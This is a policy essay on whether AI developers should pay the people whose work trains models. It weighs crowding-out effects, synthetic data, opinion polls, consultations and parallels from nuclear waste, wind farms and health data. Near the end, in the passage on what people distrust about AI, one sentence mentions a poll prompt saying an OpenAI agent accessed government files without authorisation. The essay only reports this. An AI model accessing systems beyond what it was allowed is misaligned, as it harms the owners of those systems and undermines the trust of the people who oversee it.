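Much of the best training data comes from people who never expected money, such as Wikipedia editors, and paying them might put some of them off. In an experiment by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000), Israeli nurseries began to fine parents who picked their children up late. More parents then came late, apparently because they saw lateness as something they could buy, and lateness stayed common after the nurseries dropped the fine. Similarly, a Wikipedia editor who received three cents for an evening's work might start to see editing as a badly paid job.

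Payment doesn't always discourage people from contributing. Gordon Burtch and colleagues (2018) found that paying people for online reviews led them to write more reviews, though not longer ones. Companies pay salaries to most of the programmers who work on Linux, and the operating system is still free for anyone to use. A salary rewards skilled work, but a few cents may feel like an insult, so very small royalties could be worse than none.

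Paying for each contribution would attract people who only want the money, so a forum would need to check which answers came from chatbots. Payment for access gives the owner of an open site a financial reason to close it.

Paying the institution that supports the volunteers, as Open Future's levy would do for open projects, would probably avoid these problems. Google already pays the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, for fast and reliable access to its articles, and Wikipedia is still written by volunteers and free to read. A data dividend would also be fairly harmless, because it isn't a payment for contributing.

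### Synthetic data and commissioned work

A contributor can't charge more than the developer would lose by doing without their work. Suppose a publisher's archive would add $10 million to a developer's profits. If the developer had no alternative, the publisher could ask for nearly all of that. But if the developer could instead spend $1 million on synthetic data that added $7 million, it would net $6 million without the archive, so the publisher could ask for no more than $4 million.

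Synthetic data is often a rewritten version of text that the developer already has. In 2025 Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained language models on several kinds of synthetic data. When data was plentiful, models trained on a mixture of one-third rewritten web pages and two-thirds original pages reached the same accuracy five to ten times faster than models trained on original pages alone. Textbook-style material written by a model was less useful and did worse on many subjects. Developers can therefore get more out of the human text they have, so they would pay less for additional text, but they still need human text to begin with.

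Models can also learn some skills by trial and error. In January 2025 DeepSeek described a model that learned to solve hard maths problems without worked solutions written by people, because a program could check its answers. The model had already trained on a huge amount of human text, but a mathematician hoping to sell worked solutions to DeepSeek would still have had a weaker case afterwards.

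Rewriting also makes it harder to know whom to pay, and records are already poor. Jia and colleagues cite an audit of more than 1,800 datasets in which over 70 per cent left out licence information. Suppose a developer trains a model on a novel, has it write a thousand exercises based on what it learned, and trains the next model only on those exercises. A royalty based on the text used to train the second model would pay the novelist nothing, but a levy on revenue would not have this problem.

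Developers also commission data from experts. In October 2025 Mercor, the recruiting start-up, said it was paying its 30,000 or so contractors more than $1.5 million a day. At that rate, they earn as much in about five weeks as countries have reported receiving under the Nagoya Protocol. A doctor or lawyer who can write difficult test cases therefore has bargaining power, at least until models can write the cases too. But commissioned work reduces the bargaining power of people whose data is already online. If a medical forum asks for too much money, a developer can hire doctors to answer the same questions under a contract that gives the developer the rights to the answers.

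Contributors might gain bargaining power if AI text came to dominate the web and new human writing became scarce. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that models get worse when each generation trains only on the previous one's output. Developers can avoid this by also training on the human text they already have. Scarcity would therefore mainly help people who can offer new information, such as the fix for a newly discovered software bug.

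## Do payments make the public more willing to accept AI?

Companies and governments sometimes hope that paying data contributors would make the public more comfortable with AI. Most people tell pollsters that companies should pay for the work they train AI on, but this doesn't show that payment would change their view of AI, or that any scheme has done so. Someone can want illustrators to get paid and still not want a chatbot marking her children's homework. Pollsters have measured support for payment many times, but hardly anyone has tested its effect on opinions of AI, so most of the evidence on that comes from nuclear waste, wind farms and health records.

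### Do people want companies to pay?

In a YouGov survey of 2,221 British adults, 67 per cent said companies should pay creators for content used to train AI, and 9 per cent said they should not, according to InPublishing's *Cambridge University Press & Assessment releases survey results*. The sponsor, Cambridge University Press & Assessment, earns money from publishing, and InPublishing gives neither the dates nor the exact question. But the 58-point gap is wide enough that a more neutral wording probably wouldn't reverse it.

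The technology industry gets a more favourable answer when it asks about learning instead of payment. *British Voters Back AI-Friendly Copyright Reform to Allow Research and Training* (2026) reports a poll commissioned by CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Google and Meta. British voters favoured letting AI models learn from "publicly available online content" by a margin of 14 points, which rose to 37 points among people who use AI. The question listed websites, blogs, news articles, forums and images, but not novels or songs. In May 2024, YouGov asked 12,876 American adults about training on the open internet, mentioning that it includes large amounts of copyrighted data, and found 44 per cent against and 20 per cent in favour.

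Campaigners for creators usually ask about permission. The *UK AI Compass*, from the campaign group Diffusion.Au, reports that 70 per cent of British adults think creators must give it. YouGov surveyed 2,911 people for the report in December 2025. In Australia, the record industry's association, ARIA, asked whether AI companies should still need permission even if some of them then chose to train their models elsewhere. *Four in five Australians say don't change copyright laws for big tech* reports that 78 per cent would keep the requirement, as would 71 per cent even of those who wanted AI companies to train models in Australia.

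| Sponsor | Who answered | When | What they were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge University Press & Assessment | 2,221 British adults | Not stated | Making companies pay for creators' content | 67% for, 9% against |
| CCIA | British voters | Published February 2026 | Letting AI learn from public online content | For, by 14 points |
| Diffusion.Au | 2,911 British adults | December 2025 | Requiring creators' permission | 70% for |
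| ARIA | 1,524 Australian citizens | October 2026 | Keeping the permission rule | 78% for, 9% against |
| YouGov | 12,876 American adults | May 2024 | Letting companies train on the open internet | 20% for, 44% against |

These results can be consistent, because a person could want AI to learn from public websites, want companies to pay for it, and want them to ask first. Some policies offer only part of this. A compulsory levy, for example, would pay creators but take away their right to refuse. None of these polls asked people to choose between payment and the right to refuse.

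Focus groups come closer to that choice. Talbot Mills Research's *Consolidated findings* (2026), which the Minderoo Foundation published for the campaign group SafeAI.org.au, combines surveys with discussions in several Australian cities. In six online groups in May 2026, a majority wanted AI companies to pay licence fees. The idea they liked best was a capped fee, modelled on what radio stations pay, that would be distributed to artists. Several people compared it to Spotify. Participants clearly wanted the companies to pay, rather than taxpayers or users. One asked whether creators would get "like, one cent", which is a plausible amount for a forum post.

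The report's claim of majority support for a fair deal rests on these discussions, not its survey. The groups were too small to show what share of Australians would accept a capped fee. The discussions do suggest that people who hear about the practical difficulties may settle for payment without a full veto. ARIA's respondents, who answered a short question about the law, mostly defended the veto.

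Public support for sharing the gains extends beyond paying creators. In July 2026, 69 per cent of Americans in one survey backed making AI companies hand half their stock to a public wealth fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). That is close to the British figure for paying creators, although the fund would mostly benefit people who had never sold any writing. In both cases, people may be answering a broader question about whether AI companies should keep so much of the money.

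Some evidence suggests that the public thinks contributors have a particular claim. In an experiment in *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* (2024), participants credited the most authorship of AI pictures to the users who wrote the prompts and the people whose work trained the model. The researchers had expected users to get credit but were more surprised that contributors did. They conclude that training without payment may conflict with what laypeople expect.

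Creators are mostly willing to license their work for AI training on the right terms. ALCS, the British writers' society, surveyed 13,574 of its members. Asked on what terms they would accept AI training, 96 per cent wanted fair compensation, 91 per cent permission and 87 per cent credit, according to Publishers Weekly. About 81 per cent would welcome a collective licence, and 72 per cent preferred to keep a right to opt out. ALCS has a stake in these results because it would probably help to run a collective licence. It has more than 100,000 members, so most didn't answer, and those who did may care more than the rest. Still, the survey is evidence that these writers object more to the terms than to the technology. *Foregrounding Artist Opinions* (2024), a survey of 459 visual artists, found views on AI art too nuanced to sort into for or against.

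**Consultations** produce the most one-sided results. When the British government asked for views on copyright and AI, 10,112 people and organisations replied through its website. Of these, 88 per cent wanted to require AI companies to get a licence in all cases, and 3 per cent supported the government's preferred opt-out system, according to IPWatchdog's *Respondents to UK AI Consultation Overwhelmingly Want AI Companies to License Copyrighted* (2025).

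This is weaker evidence of public opinion than the YouGov poll, even though the poll had fewer than a quarter as many respondents. A polling company chooses or weights its sample to resemble the population, while anyone can answer a consultation, and the people with most at stake have the strongest reason to do so. Organisations also campaign for responses. *Copyright and artificial intelligence*, from Britain's technology department (DSIT), counts more than 3,000 replies based on templates that interest groups had handed out. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* says that most replies reflected the views of rightsholders and the creative industries. Officials read every reply, and a consultation is a good way to collect arguments, but the 88 per cent describes only the people who replied.

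### Would payment change their view of AI?

*Generative AI and Artists* (Wang, Bell and colleagues, 2023) reports the closest thing to a direct test, a small marketing experiment with a conjoint design. People chose repeatedly between products whose features varied, which let the researchers work out how much each feature mattered without asking about it directly.

The researchers recruited 168 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and asked them to imagine buying wall art. In each choice, participants could pick one of two AI-generated pictures, priced from $14.99 to $49.99, or neither. The descriptions varied what the picture was printed on and whether the artist got nothing, a percentage of each sale, or a flat fee for letting the AI learn their style. In some descriptions, the AI used no named artist's style.

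People were more likely to choose a picture if the artist got a percentage. A flat fee seemed to help a little, but the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. People also preferred pictures that used no artist's style to pictures whose artist went unpaid. Wang and colleagues report these effects on a preference scale, not in dollars. They found that adding a named artist's style raised what people would pay by $4.67 on average, though individual amounts ranged from about $10 less to $20 more. In a separate question, 87 per cent agreed that an artist deserves fair compensation if AI uses their style.

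David Schweidel, one of the researchers, said in Goizueta Business School's *AI Art* that he was "a bit surprised" that people would pay more. The result is encouraging for anyone selling AI pictures, but it doesn't carry over easily to AI in general. The buyers had read a detailed explanation of each payment method, while a person opening a chatbot sees nothing about who got paid. Each picture also had one identifiable artist, while a chatbot's answer has millions of contributors. Most importantly, people can buy a poster without accepting the technology behind it, just as shoppers who pay extra for fair-trade coffee haven't necessarily changed their minds about the coffee industry.

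The weak result for flat fees could matter because developers mostly pay that way, as in the HarperCollins and Anthropic cases. But with 168 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The preference for pictures that used no artist's style is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that a developer could satisfy some critics by paying for their favourite artists' work or by avoiding it.

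Ehret ran a larger conjoint experiment in Germany, the United Kingdom, India, Chile and China, asking when people want governments to restrict or ban AI systems. A system's economic effects and normative features both strongly affected people's answers, though the balance between them varied considerably by country. This makes it plausible that payments would affect acceptance, but a system's economic effects on the public differ from royalties for the people whose work trained it.

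No published experiment appears to vary whether contributors were paid and then measure whether people trust AI more, use it more, or want less regulation, so the claim that payment will win over the public is still a guess. Researchers could test it by telling one group that a chatbot's developer took its data without asking or paying, a second that the developer paid, a third that it asked first, and a fourth that it did both. Detecting a rise in trust from 40 to 45 per cent would take about 1,500 people in each group, or 6,000 in all, which a national polling company could recruit in a week or two.

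### Has any scheme changed opinion?

None of the AI payment schemes has published a survey of public opinion from before and after it began. The nearest substitute is a Pew Research Center (2026) question about how much confidence Americans have in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Pew asked it in August 2024 and again, of 5,119 adults, in February 2026. Both times, 59 per cent answered "not too much" or "none", and 8 per cent had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence.

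In the eighteen months between the two surveys, HarperCollins began offering its authors money, publishers signed dozens of deals, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a piracy case. The average did not change. This is a crude test because many people had probably never heard of the payments, and those who had may have trusted Anthropic less because of the settlement. Other events could also have cancelled out a small gain. Still, the result counts against the idea that payments on the present scale improve the industry's reputation by themselves.

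The best-known evidence that offering money can reduce public support comes from Switzerland. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee interviewed 305 residents of a region in central Switzerland where the authorities were considering a store for nuclear waste. *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997) reports that 50.8 per cent said they would accept the store in their community. When the interviewers repeated the question, adding that the Swiss parliament had decided to compensate every resident, support fell to 24.6 per cent.

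The offers were large, between $2,175 and $6,525 per person per year depending on the interview, but higher offers won no more support than lower ones. When interviewers raised the offer for people who had refused, only one person changed their mind. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee also checked whether residents took a big payment as a sign of greater danger, and few did. Their explanation is that many residents had been willing to accept the waste as a civic duty, because it had to go somewhere, but the payment made them see it as a transaction, and a bad one.

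The offer was hypothetical, and the 305 people answered both questions in the same interview, so some may have changed their answer because the new question seemed to invite it. Payments also don't always reduce support. When Howard Kunreuther and colleagues (1990) asked Nevadans about storing nuclear waste in their state, tax rebates of up to $5,000 a year made no significant difference to support. Both studies suggest that cash is a poor way to get people to accept something they think is dangerous.

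Many governments have tried to win local support for wind farms with payments. A Danish law of 2009 made developers offer local residents at least a fifth of the shares in a new wind farm and compensate homeowners for lost property value. Jørgensen, Anker and Lassen (2020), in *Distributive Fairness and Local Acceptance of Wind Turbines*, found little sign that these schemes increased local support, and some neighbours saw them as bribes.

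Ownership seems to work better when the community starts the project. Charles Warren and Malcolm McFadyen (2010) compared the Scottish island of Gigha, whose residents own their turbines, with nearby Kintyre, where companies own them. Gigha's residents were more positive about wind power, although people in Kintyre mostly liked it too. The two places may have differed before anyone built a turbine, so ownership may explain only part of the gap.

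**Health data** is a closer parallel to AI training data, since a company profits from information that people gave for another reason. Kayte Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2018) surveyed 886 American adults about biobanks, which store blood and tissue samples for research. Only 23 per cent were comfortable with companies using the samples commercially, and 67 per cent wanted clear notice that this could happen. Sixty-two per cent thought profits should go only to further research, while 41 per cent supported sharing them with the public.

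Poor public notice contributed to the failure of care.data, a central database of patients' records that the NHS in England planned in 2014. The records would come from family doctors, and researchers and some companies could apply to use them. Many households never saw the leaflet about the plan, and newspapers reported that an insurance industry body had already obtained hospital records. More than a million people opted out, and the government closed the programme in 2016. Patients weren't offered money, so the case doesn't show whether payment would have helped, but they objected to who would see their records and to not being asked.

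### Fair payment or bribe?

The same sum can look like a wage or a bribe, depending partly on whether it settles a debt or buys agreement. A novelist whose book is already in a dataset thinks the developer owes her something, so she sees a cheque as overdue pay. The Swiss residents were not yet owed anything. Parliament was offering them money for a decision they had still to make, and people who take money in that position may feel they have sold their vote.

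This suggests that paying authors, musicians and photographers is unlikely to backfire as the Swiss offer did. Few of them regard training a commercial chatbot as a civic duty, so there is little sense of duty for the money to displace. Wikipedia editors are an exception, because they might take a few cents as an insult. Payments to everyone are riskier. If a company facing public opposition offered each household $500 a year to let it build a more powerful AI system, people who feared the system would have good reason to see the money as a bribe, and others might start to wonder whether the system was dangerous.

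Acceptance also depends on the form of payment. *Compensating for Public Harms* (Carol Mansfield, George Van Houtven and Joel Huber, 2002) argues that people prefer public goods to money when a project harms a whole community. Everyone can see a new clinic or park, and no one has to feel bribed. For AI, this suggests funding libraries and open projects rather than paying tiny individual royalties. The evidence is only indirect, because few people experience the use of their old forum posts as a harm to their community.

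Procedural fairness, above all whether people had a say, is what most often separates the successes from the failures. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler found from interviews with Chicago residents that their view of the police and courts depended more on whether they had been treated fairly than on whether they got the result they wanted. Jeremy Firestone and colleagues (2018) found something similar among Americans who live near wind turbines. Those who thought the planning process had been fair had more positive attitudes, and they tended to think it fair if the developer had been open and the community could influence the outcome. Some of the effect may run the other way, since people who like their turbines may remember the planning more favorably.

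Sweden's nuclear waste programme shows how a payment can avoid looking like a bribe. Two municipalities, Östhammar and Oskarshamn, were candidates for a permanent store for spent fuel. In 2009 the industry's waste company, SKB, agreed to a development package for both, worth up to 2 billion kronor. About three-quarters of the benefits were to go to the municipality that did not get the store, so nobody could say that the money was the reason to volunteer. Each municipality could also veto the project. Östhammar was chosen, which entitled it to the smaller share, and its council approved the project by a large majority in 2020.

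The Swedes had other reasons to agree, because both places already had nuclear plants that employed many residents. Still, the Swedish arrangement gave people the power to refuse, and the money didn't depend on their answer. A collecting society for AI could do something similar by paying a creator for past training whether or not she licenses her next book. Developers often bundle the two instead, so a publisher that wants compensation for old articles has to sell access to new ones.

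Consent also has to be free and informed. In discussion groups run by Talbot Mills Research, Australian workers talked about employers who use AI to monitor staff, and many argued that agreeing in order to keep a job isn't a free choice. "There's consent, and then there's, you know, consent," one said. The creative workers interviewed by Kyi and colleagues wanted to know whether a company would train on their work and how long it would keep it. Providing this information is cheap compared with paying royalties.

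### What people distrust about AI

Payment can improve opinions of AI only to the extent that people's objections are about unpaid training. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of about 1,300 American adults each, from the spring and summer of 2026. Respondents said whether they expected AI to affect various areas of life positively or negatively over ten years.

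| Area | Expect a negative effect | What payment to contributors could do |
|---|---|---|
| Personal privacy and data security | 69% | Little; a market in personal data could make it worse |
| Children's safety online | 61% | Nothing |
| Employment and jobs | 58% | A large dividend could replace some lost income; royalties would reach few workers |
| Accuracy of news and information online | 51% | Help to keep some newsrooms open |
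| The creative arts | 43% | Address the complaint directly |

By easing worries about the arts, payments could reassure at most the 43 per cent of people who have such worries. Some of them presumably dislike AI pictures and songs whether or not anyone receives royalties. Many must also worry about privacy or jobs, and those objections would remain. Payments might matter more to young people, since 53 per cent of those under 30 expected AI to harm the arts, compared with 32 per cent of those aged 65 or over.

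Survey results from Australia are similar. In the January 2026 survey of 2,010 adults by Talbot Mills Research, 72 per cent were concerned about copyright problems from AI training, which ranked fourteenth of 17 worries. Misinformation and criminal misuse ranked highest, at 84 per cent each. The percentages are close together, so copyright is not a fringe issue, but it doesn't distinguish people who trust AI from those who don't. In the May focus groups, the researchers showed 34 people a set of safeguards and asked which three would most increase their trust in AI. They chose privacy and the misuse of data most often. Paying creators wasn't among the options, so the results don't show how it would compare with the others.

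British surveys also found worries that payments would not address. DSIT found that 74 per cent of the public were concerned that AI might give them inaccurate information. NatCen, a British social research institute, found that 58 per cent wanted an independent regulator to make sure that companies use AI safely, and that people cared more about understanding how an AI system reaches a decision than about greater accuracy. Incidents can also reduce trust. When ARIA's pollsters told Australians that an OpenAI agent had accessed government files without authorisation, 68 per cent said they trusted AI companies less as a result. Questions that give people bad news will get strong answers, but a licensing deal seems unlikely to raise trust by as much.

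Payments are most likely to win over people who object to who gets rich from AI. In Diffusion.Au's British poll, 68 per cent thought the gains from AI would go to billionaires and corporations, and only 10 per cent thought they would reach ordinary people. In a May 2026 CBS News and YouGov survey of 2,064 adults, most Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Royalties for novelists wouldn't address either worry. A dividend or a public stake in AI companies might, if the payments were large enough to notice. Alaska's oil dividend shows that an equal payment can stay popular for decades, but it hasn't been shown to make Alaskans fonder of oil companies.

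The scheme would also need an administrator. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 62 per cent in 2024 to 67 per cent in 2026, so a federally run fund would start with less public confidence than the companies paying into it. Australians in the Talbot Mills groups were warier of industry. They doubted the government's speed and competence but still wanted it in charge, because they thought companies had too great a stake in the outcome.

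The most immediate test of whether payments can win acceptance may come from data centres rather than training data. The share of Americans who oppose new data centres in their own area rose from 49 to 61 per cent between the two Annenberg surveys, about four months apart. Data centres, like wind farms, have neighbours, and the companies that build them can offer lower electricity bills or money for local services. Residents in most places have not yet given permission, so how the companies make the offer, and whether a town can turn it down, could matter as much as the amount.
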